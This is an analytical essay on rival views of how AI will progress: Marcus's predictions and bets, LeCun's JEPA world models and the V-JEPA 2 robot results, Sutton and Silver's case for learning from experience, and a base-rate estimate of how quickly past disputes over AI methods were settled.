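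Marcus has a stronger case when he says that mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the answers. He says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who is much more alarmed and expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". So Marcus and Yudkowsky agree that the methods work because the results can be tested. They disagree about how much else the methods will work on, and in particular whether AI research is testable enough. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* leaves open whether such ability extends far beyond mathematics and coding.

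### What the two sides could have fixed beforehand

Before the bet, Marcus and Brundage would have had to agree whether a language model with a proof checker counts for Marcus's theory, against it, or for neither side. They could have tied the answer to an experiment that gives the same 20 papers to a current model with the proof checker Lean, the same model without Lean, and a 2022 model with Lean. The second run would show how much Lean contributes, and the third would show how much the newer model contributes. If the second and third runs both failed, which seems likely, both Lean and the newer model would be necessary, and neither side could claim all the credit.

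Bai and colleagues ran a small experiment of this type. They compared two language models, GPT-5.6-Terra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on three papers, keeping Lean, the libraries and the tools the same. Both models correctly translated all 11 statements from one of the papers. To find out how much the model matters, they would have to include a much weaker one.

The tasks also needed numbers. For the film task, Marcus and Brundage could have required a system to answer questions about 20 new films with no more mistakes than typical adults who had just watched them. They could have replaced the prize-winning books and screenplays with work that a competent professional produces in a week, and limited the hours of human help. They could also have named the judges at the start and dropped any task that AI systems are about as likely to complete whether or not LLMs are sufficient for AGI.

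### Marcus's other predictions

The rule for scoring Marcus's other predictions should not depend on sympathy for him. The rule here is to take each prediction literally, treat hedged claims as firm, and use the deadline he gave, or five years if he gave none.

| Prediction | Deadline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning may be approaching a wall (2018) | 2023 | Wrong |
| No AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 (2024) | End of 2025 | Right |
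| Deep learning may be reaching diminishing returns (2022) | March 2027 | Open, probably wrong |
| Verifiable methods will help mathematics more than other fields (2024) | 2029 | Open, right so far |
| No AGI by 2029, judged by five tests (2022) | End of 2029 | Open |
| Pure LLMs will still hallucinate in 2029 (2025) | 2029 | Open |

Marcus made the first prediction in his paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. Within five years, GPT-3 was writing fluent prose and ChatGPT had made language models famous, so the prediction was wrong if taken literally. He can say that he meant reliability and understanding, which improved more slowly. The 2022 version of the prediction is doing no better, because models improved quickly on ARC's tests, though he could answer that much of this improvement came from reinforcement learning and tools instead of larger text predictors.

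Marcus says he first anticipated hallucinations in large neural networks in 2001, long before anyone had built a large language model. That warning turned out to be very useful, but he gets no credit for it under the rule's five-year deadline.

Two of Marcus's predictions were bets he offered Elon Musk. In 2022 Musk said AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. For Musk to win, an AI would have to pass three of five tests, which covered films, novels, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing bug-free code and converting proofs. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) report in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that other people raised the pool to $500,000 and that Musk had not replied. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. After an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million,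 Marcus challenged Musk again in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. He did not take this bet either.

Marcus would have won the second bet, because at the end of 2025 the best systems still failed many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that ordinary people had solved. He could easily lose the first, which would mean that AGI had arrived by a definition he helped write. In January 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 96 percent chance that AI would reach more than two of his proposed achievements before 2030. They also favoured him against Brundage, which is consistent because the 2029 offer allows two more years than the Brundage bet and does not require prize-winning books.

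The prediction about hallucination is one of nine for 2029 on Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, where traders gave it a 67 percent chance of coming true. Marcus added that alternative architectures might do better, which could make the prediction hard to judge. If every commercial model in 2029 has search and a code interpreter, there may be no "pure" LLM left to test. The market's creator found Marcus's scoring of his own 2024 predictions debatable and chose to judge the 2029 predictions by general consensus.

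Marcus's bet against Nathan Young on Waymo and Tesla robotaxis also falls due this month. In June 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet Gary Marcus vs Nathan Young* (2025) gave Marcus a 65.6 percent chance of winning.

Marcus was right to reject Musk's 2025 date for AGI, which is fair evidence that he judges the near future better than Musk does. It is much weaker evidence for neurosymbolic AI, because many people who expect LLMs to reach AGI also thought 2025 was too soon.

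## World models and learning from experience as rivals to language models

Marcus wants to add symbols to neural networks. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton accept neural networks but think language models learn from the wrong material. LeCun wants machines to learn how the physical world works, at first mainly by watching it. Sutton wants them to act and learn from the results. LeCun has given time frames for some of his claims. In January 2025 he said language models had a shelf life of "three to five years", and nearly two of those years have passed.

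### How a JEPA works

LeCun explained his objection to current methods that month at Davos, in a session transcribed by the World Economic Forum. A language model can handle uncertainty about the next word by giving a probability to every word in the dictionary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a ball might roll left or right and a system has to draw a single picture, a blur of both has the lowest expected error by the usual measure. The system also wastes resources on details nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

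His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a summary of what comes next instead of the pixels or words themselves. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, use a simple version with two networks. The encoder turns a video frame *oₜ* into a list of numbers *zₜ*, called a representation. The predictor takes that list and an action *aₜ*, such as a movement of a robot's arm, and estimates the list for the next frame:

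$$z_t=\text{enc}(o_t),\qquad \hat z_{t+1}=\text{pred}(z_t,a_t),\qquad \text{error}=\lVert \hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error. The encoder can therefore omit the leaves, because including them would only make the next list harder to predict.

The encoder can also leave out everything. If it gives every frame the same list, the predictor is always right but the model is useless. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPAs has gone into preventing it. Maes and colleagues add a penalty that grows as the lists for different frames depart from a bell-shaped cloud. They check the cloud's shape along 1,024 random directions. A collapsed encoder puts every frame at one point, so its penalty is large. Their model has only 15 million weights and trains on one GPU in a few hours.

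Some uncertainty remains even after a model leaves out detail. A driver needs to know whether the car ahead might turn left or right, so a good encoder has to keep that information, but a standard JEPA predicts only one outcome. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), researchers have a version that represents several possible futures, but they have studied it only in theory and on toy problems. The survey also notes that people cannot read a JEPA's predictions, which are lists of numbers, whereas anyone can watch a predicted video.

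### A robot arm that plans from photographs

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at Meta with LeCun as a co-author, reports the best-known JEPA result on robots. The researchers first trained an encoder with about a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid patches of each clip and had the model predict the representations of the missing patches, which taught it what usually happens. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of robot-arm video and a record of the arm's movements, which taught the model what the arm's actions do.

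To give the robot a task, a person shows it a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns this photograph and the current camera view into representations. The computer then makes up several hundred movements at random, and the predictor estimates where each would lead. The computer scores a movement *a* by the distance between the predicted representation and that of the goal:

$$\text{score}(a)=\lVert \text{pred}(z_{\text{now}},a)-z_{\text{goal}}\rVert_1$$

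The system keeps the movements with the lowest scores, tries new ones close to them, and repeats this about ten times. The arm then makes the best movement, which covers 13 centimetres at most. The camera takes another image and the process starts again.

The team tested this on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The main baseline was Octo, a model that learns to copy recorded robot movements. Octo had trained on over a million recordings, plus the full dataset from which the 62 hours came. Each figure below covers 20 attempts:

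| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The robot did better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one, even though picking up a cup requires grasping it. With only 20 attempts per task, that difference could be due to chance. Most of the gaps between V-JEPA 2 and Octo are too large to be explained by chance.

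Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a model that predicts video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement and never succeeded in picking up and placing an object. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and evaluated ten times as many candidate movements, so it was about 150 times faster per candidate. This supports LeCun's argument that predicting pixels is a wasteful way to plan.

The planning was modest. In the comparison with Cosmos, both models planned only one movement ahead. For picking up and placing, people also gave the robot two intermediate photographs, one of the arm gripping the object and one of the object near its destination, so people did most of the long-range planning. The team also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked.

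Neither Octo nor Cosmos is a large language model, so the robot results provide little evidence about whether LLMs fall short. A more relevant experiment in the paper gave systems a video of someone cooking and five guesses at what the person would do one second later. V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7 out of 100, while PlausiVL, which is built on a language model and has eight times as many weights, scored 27.6. This is fair evidence that watching video teaches something that language models of 2024 had not learned. But the lead was over one older system and only in kitchens, and V-JEPA 2's accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead.

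### World models that do predict the picture

LeCun said at Davos that predicting video with the methods behind language models was "completely intractable". Several companies have since built world models that produce video, and they work better than his remark suggests. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a transformer that takes in text, images, video and 3D scenes and generates what comes next. World Labs says the model can produce up to a minute of high-resolution video and keeps improving with more training compute. Atlas is much closer to a language model than LeCun expected a useful video model to be, although it differs from one by also using diffusion.

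Odyssey, a Californian company, says a system based on its model Odyssey-3 controlled several robot arms after a few dozen hours of demonstrations. According to Inc. Russia, the arms recovered from failed grasps even though the demonstrations contained none. Odyssey also reports a score of 66.1 on a test of physical behaviour in generated video, using a selection method that chose the best of eight videos for each task. Without that selection, the average score was 63.4.

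In November, a university in Abu Dhabi released a design that mixes the two approaches. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) describes a model that predicts changes in an internal representation, as a JEPA does, and then turns the result back into video so that people can compare it with what happened.

LeCun claims that human-level AI needs a world model and that a JEPA is the right way to build one. These claims should be scored separately, because if Atlas or Odyssey-3 leads to capable robots, he will have been right about world models but wrong about JEPAs.

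### The forecast of January 2025

The shelf life was one of several predictions that LeCun made in the same session at Davos:

| Prediction | Due |
|---|---|
| A new paradigm for AI architectures will emerge | January 2028 to January 2030 |
| His team will have systems with some common sense that learn by observing and interacting, if its plan succeeds on schedule | January 2028 to January 2030 |
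| Nobody "in their right mind" will use LLMs, at least as the central component of an AI system | January 2030 |
| LLMs are "not going to be with us" | January 2030 |

None of these is due yet. The first is the easiest to satisfy, and a generous judge might say that Atlas and V-JEPA 2 already satisfy it. The last is almost certain to fail if taken literally, because companies have built language models into a lot of software and will not remove them all within three years.

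The prediction about the central component is the interesting one, but the word "nobody" makes it much harder to fulfil. Vapnik lost a 1995 bet, which LeCun witnessed, because of the same word. It would be fairer to ask whether most leading AI systems still have a language model at their centre.

LeCun mostly gave no dates for his predictions in 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes him in January calling world models "the next AI revolution". In March, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he said that language models were becoming really good at writing code and would probably become more useful wherever code helps. This is hard to reconcile with everyone abandoning them by 2030, but it is consistent with his older and broader claim that they will not reach human-level intelligence.

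He has also varied the strength of that broader claim. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* records him saying in May 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI, which leaves room for language models with something added. In June 2026 the Observer reported him as saying that better language models could be one path but were "kind of a slow way". Taken literally, this is a claim about which approach to prioritize, since a slow path can still reach the goal. But "could be one path" is the newspaper's paraphrase, and by September he was saying that language models were not a viable path at all, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). His settled view is probably still that they are insufficient.

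He has also reportedly spoken of five years counted from June 2026. If he meant the same prediction, its last date moved from January 2030 to June 2031. That 17-month delay matches the time that had passed since Davos, so the change would still be five years away. However, he may have meant how long world models need to mature, and a new technology can take longer to mature than an old one takes to lose its place. The simplest policy is to hold him to the original date and score any later forecast separately.

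### What "central component" leaves open

A judge in January 2030 will need a way to decide which part of a system is central. It could be the largest part, the part that chooses what the system does, or the part whose removal would do the most damage.

These rules can give different answers for the same system. Assran and colleagues connected their video encoder to a language model to answer questions about videos. The language model has most of the weights and produces the answers, so it is central by the first two rules. But the system needs the encoder to process video and the language model to produce answers, so the third rule gives no clear answer.

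Success in robotics would also be hard to credit to one paradigm. Many robot controllers are vision-language-action models, which usually start from a model trained on text and images and then learn to output movements. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes VLA-JEPA, which adds a JEPA-style world model to the training of such a controller. If robots like this succeed, LeCun could credit the world model, while a defender of language models could say that a language model had learned another skill.

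A usable rule would be based on the origin of the part that chooses a system's outputs. The two sides could agree on a list of the ten most widely used AI systems in January 2030 and ask each company whether that part began as a model trained mainly to predict text. If most did, LeCun's forecast would have failed, even if those systems also contained world models. If most began as something else, he would have won. The rule would still work if the name changed, which he has said may be necessary because the new systems will not be generative in today's sense.

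### The four limits

LeCun based his forecast on the claim that intelligent behaviour requires understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and complex planning, and that language models were "not capable of any of this". He dismissed attempts to add these abilities, calling them warts on the model.

LeCun's claim that language models cannot reason has held up worst. Since he made it, they have solved most of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and helped to prove famous conjectures. He gave a possible answer at Davos, before these results, when he said that language is easy for machines because it consists of discrete symbols, which is why they could already pass the bar exam and solve equations. Mathematics is discrete too, so he could have expected progress there. But then he should have limited his claim to reasoning about the physical world.

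The evidence on planning is divided. GPT-6 Astra could hardly have played the ARC-AGI-3 games so efficiently without planning, but those games are much tidier than the real world. TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026) reports a newer version of LeCun's claim, that general and reliable agents will have to be based on world models. This version is easier to test if someone defines "reliable". But Astra built its own models of the games, so a language model may be able to meet LeCun's requirement without his architecture.

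LeCun was closer to the truth about memory. A language model's weights normally stay the same after release, so it does not remember yesterday's work unless its harness saves something. A harness with better memory greatly improved Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. The added memory works, even if LeCun could call it an inelegant add-on, and his own models do not yet have better memory. V-JEPA 2 takes in clips of up to 16 seconds, and training on longer clips did not improve its results further on the team's tests.

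His strongest case is still the physical world. He pointed out in 2025 that no robot could do what a cat can do, and none is known to have done so since. The robot arms in V-JEPA 2 failed to grasp a box three times out of four. Odyssey's results are more encouraging, but the company reported them itself and they involve a video model. Language models have advanced most in 2026 on tasks done on a computer, which is roughly what his view predicts. A defender of language models would have predicted much the same, because companies have far more text and code to train on than recordings of robots.

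### A child's first sixteen thousand hours

LeCun supports his view of the physical world by comparing the amount of data a language model trains on with the amount a young child sees. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he repeated this calculation at a Paris conference in July 2026. A large language model trains on up to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or roughly 9 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person several hundred thousand years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, so the child has received about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes, slightly more than the model.

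The calculation makes it plausible that text leaves out a great deal. But it counts bytes, and most of the bytes in a video repeat the previous moment or record irrelevant details. JEPA is based on this observation, so LeCun cannot assume that a child learns something about the world from every byte that reaches the brain.

V-JEPA 2 also shows that the amount of video is not the whole explanation. It trained on over a million hours of video, more than 60 times a four-year-old's waking life, though at low resolution, and then still needed video of a moving robot before it could plan anything. Children also learn by doing things, such as dropping cups, and seeing what happens, which Sutton thinks is what matters.

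### Sutton's objection

During training, a language model predicts text that has already been written, so its predictions don't affect what comes next. In Sutton's view, such a model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. He told Dwarkesh Patel in a September 2025 interview that language models have no goal in the outside world. Without one, he argued, there is no way to judge whether a model's output is right, so it cannot learn from ordinary life as animals do.

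*The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton's 2019 essay, favours general methods that exploit computing power over methods that build in human knowledge. People often quote it in support of language models, but Sutton regards training on human text as partly a way of building in human knowledge.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Richard Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, argue that AI developers are running out of high-quality human data and that imitation cannot take a system far beyond what people already know. They think an agent should instead get most of its data from its own interaction with the world, because that supply grows as the agent improves.

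"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in Lean. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, using a proof checker to identify which ones worked. The paper also describes a hypothetical health assistant that would follow someone for months and learn from measurements such as heart rate and sleep, instead of from a person's opinion of its advice. Such opinions are a poor guide because people can approve of advice that would fail in practice and reject advice that would work.

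### How language models absorbed reinforcement learning

The obvious reply is that language models already learn from consequences. DeepSeek's training of R1 shows how. The model attempts the same mathematics problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward *rᵢ*, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each attempt then receives a score relative to the rest of its group:

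$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, without anyone having to write out a solution for the model to copy.

Silver and Sutton knew about this. They cite DeepSeek's work as an early sign of the era they describe, but they want a good deal more:

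| What Silver and Sutton ask for | Language models with reinforcement learning in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A continuous stream of experience over months or years | Mostly separate tasks, with fixed weights after release |
| Actions and observations beyond conversation | Common in software, rare in the physical world |
| Rewards from the environment instead of human judgement | Common where a program can check the result |
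| Reasoning that does not copy human thought | Starts from human writing, then changes with training |

Language models have therefore absorbed part of the learning-from-experience approach. Sutton's complaint that they only imitate people describes the first round of training accurately but the second much less well. The complaint is no longer true of current systems, so critics who repeat it need to say which of the missing features matters.

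The formula also shows why defenders of language models think imitation has to come first. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A network with random weights would produce gibberish and fail every time. Training on human text improves it enough that some attempts succeed. AlphaProof fits this account, since DeepMind built it on a pretrained language model.

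The best answer comes from Silver's own work. In 2017 his team trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games, and it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That earlier version had started by learning from human games. However, Go is unusually well suited to this approach because a program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength. It wins about half its games from the first day, so it always has something to learn from. Nobody has an equivalent of self-play for running a laboratory or repairing a car.

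### A result that would tell the two views apart

Sutton and Silver expect reinforcement learning to improve language models, and so do the companies that build them. More successes like R1 or Astra will therefore not settle the dispute, because they are about equally likely whichever side is right.

The two sides disagree about how the benefit of human text changes as experience accumulates. Researchers could test this using two agents with the same architecture and total computing budget. One would use part of the budget to predict human text before acting, and the other would use all of it to act. Both would work in the same environments, and the researchers would measure their success after a million actions, ten million, a hundred million and so on. The environments should give clear results but not let an agent train against itself, so that the findings are relevant beyond games.

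The agent with human text would almost certainly lead at first, so its early lead would not count for either side. If the other agent closed the gap and overtook it, as happened in Go, that would be strong evidence for Sutton. If the gap stayed the same or grew, imitation would look like a good foundation rather than a handicap. If the agent without text learned nothing, that would count against the view that experience is enough with today's methods, though Sutton could still blame the learning algorithm. He has said that current methods do not generalise well, so he should state before the experiment which algorithm he is willing to be judged by.

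A second difference concerns continual learning, where a system keeps improving from its own work after release, but that difference will have to be tested in the coming years.

Testing LeCun's view requires a different experiment, because he and Sutton disagree about how much a machine can learn by watching. Researchers could give a JEPA and a controller built on a language model the same robot arm and the same hours of robot data, then set them long tasks without providing photographs of the intermediate steps. They could also test a controller that had not been trained on internet video. If the JEPA performed best but the controller without video came close, the result would support Sutton's view more than LeCun's.

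### What the companies have promised

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs in Paris. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to the Observer, from investors including Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Eric Schmidt. It plans to work on industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and health care. It says it aims to build safe, controllable systems that understand the world, have persistent memory, and can reason and plan. These are the four abilities LeCun said language models lacked, so the company has in effect adopted his list as its own test.

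The company has not set a date for taking the test. In March, The News International found no timetable for a first world model. In September, Michael Rabbat, a co-founder of the company and co-author of *V-JEPA 2*, said that it was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). LeCun's only guidance at the June conference was to rule out "a country of geniuses in a data center next year".

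Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. According to press reports in early 2026, the company was raising about $1 billion. It intends to build a system that learns from its own experience instead of from human data. The system has no known public deadline either.

Brown University (2026), reporting on a lecture LeCun gave there, takes AMI's funding as a sign that investors are coming around to his view. In the same lecture, LeCun described the hundreds of billions of dollars behind language models as a bet on something that was "complete BS". He is right not to treat that money as evidence for language models, but AMI's funding, which is several hundred times smaller, is then not good evidence for his view either.

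Investors can also put money into a company that they expect to fail. Suppose AMI would be worth $100 billion if LeCun is right and nothing if he is wrong. At a valuation of $3.5 billion, an investor would break even on average if the chance of success were about 4 percent, ignoring later share issues and the wait. Nvidia has even less need to believe him, because it sells chips to companies that build language models and can profit whichever approach succeeds.

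The funding makes the dispute easier to test. Rosenblatt's supporters could say that neural networks never had enough money for a fair trial, and until recently LeCun and Sutton could have said something similar. They still have far less money than the companies that build language models. But if in 2030 a robot with a JEPA still needs a person to photograph each stage of its task, lack of money will be a much weaker excuse.

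## How past disputes over AI methods ended, and how fast

In January 2025, Yann LeCun predicted that language models would last another three to five years, which implied that an argument among AI researchers would end within that time. Earlier arguments of this kind usually took much longer to end. Comparing them gives a rough base rate (how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases) and some idea of what changed people's minds.

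### A catalogue from 1983

In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), Allen Newell, a founder of symbolic AI who took part in many of the field's early arguments, listed every issue he thought had been prominent, with the years it began and ended. Thirty of them began in 1955 or later. Fourteen of these had ended by the time he wrote, thirteen after ten years and one after fifteen. He also guessed, "just for fun", that another would end in 1985.

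Newell rounded all these dates to multiples of five and called his dating "highly approximate, if not downright speculative". A dispute he listed as lasting ten years could have lasted anywhere from about five to fifteen.

Many of the disputes ended because the two sides stopped talking to each other. In the late 1950s, people who built pattern-recognition networks went to the same conferences as people who wrote problem-solving programs. By 1965 they had mostly separated, with the first group in electrical engineering departments and the second in computer science. In 1971 the organisers of a major AI conference decided to stop accepting papers purely about pattern recognition. Newell thought theories built on such different kinds of system were almost impossible to compare, which may be why neither side had to admit defeat.

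Disputes that end this way can easily start again. Six of Newell's fourteen disputes had returned by 1983, including the one about whether to study learning. Olazaran (1993) likewise describes the perceptron controversy as closing in the second half of the 1960s and reopening almost twenty years later.

Newell's list ends in 1983, and he seldom names a winner. Many of his issues concern the boundaries of the field, such as whether AI belongs with psychology, more than the choice between methods. A table of winners therefore needs other cases. Three of the best known come from chess, speech recognition and machine translation.

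### Knowledge against search in chess

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described two ways for a computer to choose a chess move. It could examine every sequence of moves to a fixed depth, or use knowledge of the game to pick out a few promising sequences and examine those further. The first way looked hopeless because a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each player means examining 30⁶, or 729 million, positions.

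Many researchers therefore tried to give their programs a human player's judgement. But fast computers made searching easier, and programs that examined nearly everything were doing very well by the mid-1970s. Newell says they looked at a million positions per move.

On 11 May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue won its match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to *The Rise of Statistical Learning (1993–2006)*, Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. At three minutes a move, that is 36 billion positions per move, or 36,000 times as many as the programs Newell described. Over 22 years, that is a doubling about every year and a half, roughly the pace at which computer chips were improving, although Deep Blue also had chips designed for chess.

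Sutton (2019) recalls in *The Bitter Lesson* that most computer-chess researchers were dismayed by Deep Blue's win. They said that brute force might have won this time but was not a general strategy, and that people did not play chess that way. They were partly right about generality, because Deep Blue's kind of search was not enough for Go, which has many more legal moves. Computers took another twenty years to master Go, and they had to learn from games against themselves as well as search.

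Deep Blue also contained a lot of chess knowledge. Its engineers worked with a grandmaster and gave it thousands of hand-adjusted features for judging a position. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced such features with a neural network that taught itself. It beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. This showed that chess knowledge mattered, but that a machine could learn it better than people could write it down.

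### Rules, statistics and networks in speech

In 1971 the US defence research agency ARPA, later DARPA, started a five-year programme on understanding speech. A committee under Newell had already set the targets, including a vocabulary of 1,000 words and errors on fewer than 10 percent of sentences. Most entrants used hand-written knowledge about words, grammar and the sounds of English. Others preferred hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a series of hidden states, each producing sounds with certain probabilities. A computer can estimate these from recordings.

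A statistical recogniser chooses the words *W* that make this product largest:

$$P(W)\times P(\text{sound}\mid W)$$

The first factor is how common the words are, and the second is how well they fit the recording. Suppose the probabilities for fit are 0.3 for "she bought I scream" and 0.2 for "she bought ice cream". If the second sentence is a thousand times more common, the recogniser scores it about 670 times higher, without anyone having to write a rule about what people buy.

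Sutton slightly oversimplifies when he says that statistical methods won this contest. Harpy, the system that met the targets in 1976, took the idea of searching one large network of states from an earlier Markov-model system, but its builders filled the network with hand-written grammar and pronunciations. Statistical methods won more clearly in the 1980s, and by about 1988 hidden Markov models were leading DARPA's tests. The contest had a date, a measure and a threshold, but no rule for deciding which method deserved the credit when a hybrid succeeded.

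Researchers next tried neural networks on speech, in the late 1980s, but hidden Markov models stayed ahead for another twenty years. In 2011 Microsoft researchers reported that a deep network had reduced the share of wrong words in recorded telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. The next year researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM jointly described similar gains. Their systems still contained hidden Markov models. The network replaced only the part that scored how well each sound fitted each state, and later systems did without hidden Markov models altogether.

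### The same sequence in translation

Work on machine translation began in the early 1950s, according to Newell, and for decades it relied mainly on dictionaries and hand-written rules. In 1990 researchers at IBM proposed using the formula from speech recognition. To translate a French sentence, their program looked for the English sentence with the highest product of two probabilities, one for how natural the English was and one for how well it matched the French. The program estimated both probabilities from text, including the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French.

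The decisive test came in 2005, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared systems on Arabic and Chinese. Google's statistical system came first in both, and Systran, the best-known rule-based system, finished far behind. The test scored translations by how many short runs of words they shared with human translations. This measure probably favoured statistical systems, because they assemble translations from phrases that people have used. But Google, which had a commercial reason to choose the better system, replaced Systran with its own on its translation website in 2007.

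Neural networks took over translation much faster. In 2014 two groups showed that a network trained on pairs of sentences could translate about as well as a good statistical system. In 2016 Google reported that its network made 60 percent fewer errors than its statistical system on simple sentences, as judged by people, and began switching to the network. *Neurons Spike Back* (2018) counts translation among the spectacular successes of neural networks since 2010, after a long period when the symbolic camp mocked and ostracised them.

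### The disputes compared

The table covers disputes in which two sides backed different methods for the same problem. The start date is that of an early clear statement of the question, and the end date is the year of the result that most specialists came to regard as decisive. The last four disputes are still open.

| Question | Began | Settled | Years | Kind of settlement | Who prevailed | What the winner took from the loser |
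|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: knowledge or search? | 1950 | 1997 | 47 | Match with the world champion | Search | Hand-written chess knowledge |
| Can networks with several layers learn? | 1969 | 1986 | 17 | Demonstration, after a loss of interest | Networks | Little |
| Speech: rules or statistics? | 1971 | About 1988 | 17 | Shared tests | Statistics | Pronunciation dictionaries |
| Past tense: rules or networks? | 1986 | No | 40 so far | None | Neither | – |
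| Speech: statistics or neural networks? | About 1990 | 2012 | 22 | Shared tests | Neural networks | Hidden Markov models, at first |
| Translation: rules or statistics? | 1990 | 2005 | 15 | Shared test, then commercial use | Statistics | Little |
| Images: support vector machines or neural networks? | 1995 | 2012 | 17 | Shared test | Neural networks | Little |
| Translation: statistics or neural networks? | 2014 | 2016 | 2 | Shared tests and commercial use | Neural networks | Translated texts and scoring methods |
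| Are neural networks enough without symbols? | 2018 | No | 8 so far | None yet | – | Language models use symbolic tools |
| Can deep learning handle unfamiliar puzzles? | 2019 | Only for particular tests | 7 so far | Shared tests | Deep learning, on those tests | Search and written programs |
| Transformers or a successor? | 2022 | Due January 2027 | – | Bet on shared tests | Transformers lead | Some hybrids |
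| Language models or world models and experience? | 2025 | No | 1 so far | None yet | – | Reinforcement learning |

A shared test or a public match settled six of the seven disputes that have ended. No theorem settled any of them. Theorems about perceptrons helped end interest in neural networks for a while, even though they had not answered the question in dispute. Five of the eight older disputes ended within 17 years.

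In at least three disputes, most specialists still backed the eventual loser five years after the dispute began. In 1974, few believed in multilayer neural networks. In 1995, speech recognition was still dominated by hidden Markov models, which neural networks later replaced. In 2000, few believed in neural networks for recognising images. Most experts in 2030 could therefore be wrong about which paradigm will succeed, even after five years to consider it.

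### One in eight

Only one of the eight older disputes, the one between statistical and neural translation, ended within five years. The simple proportion is 12.5 percent, but eight cases are too few for the true rate to be that precise. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to allow for this. If *k* of *n* cases had a given outcome, the estimated probability for the next case is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}=\frac{1+1}{8+2}=0.20$$

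The rule starts by assuming that every rate between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely. This in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which keeps a short record from producing an extreme estimate. On the same assumption, there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate is between about 3 and 48 percent, which could mean anything from "almost never" to "about half the time".

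Even this range is too narrow, because it assumes the dates are settled. If we accept Sutton's account of ARPA's contest, statistics won in 1976, so speech becomes a second dispute that ended within five years and the estimate rises to 30 percent. If the abandonment of neural networks in the early 1970s also counts as an ending, though the wrong one, the estimate rises to 40 percent. But a few researchers tried to translate with small neural networks in the 1990s. If the translation dispute is dated from their work, no dispute ended within five years, and the estimate falls to 10 percent.

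The rule also requires the cases to be independent, and they are not. The IBM group that proposed statistical translation came largely from speech recognition and reused that field's formula. Geoffrey Hinton helped to revive neural networks in the 1980s and later helped them win in speech and images. Ilya Sutskever helped to build the network that won in images in 2012 and, two years later, one of the first successful translation networks. The neural network victories in speech, images and translation all depended on larger datasets and faster chips. If those three count as one dispute, there are six cases, none settled quickly, and the estimate is 12.5 percent.

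Famous disputes are probably not typical either. People remember arguments that lasted decades or ended in a dramatic reversal, while an argument that two groups settle with one experiment may leave only a few papers. This would make the estimate too low. Newell's catalogue probably has the same bias. By his dates, none of its 27 issues that began between 1955 and 1975 ended within five years, so Laplace's rule puts the chance of an issue ending that quickly at about 3 percent. But he rounded his dates to the nearest five years, so he could easily have missed a short dispute.

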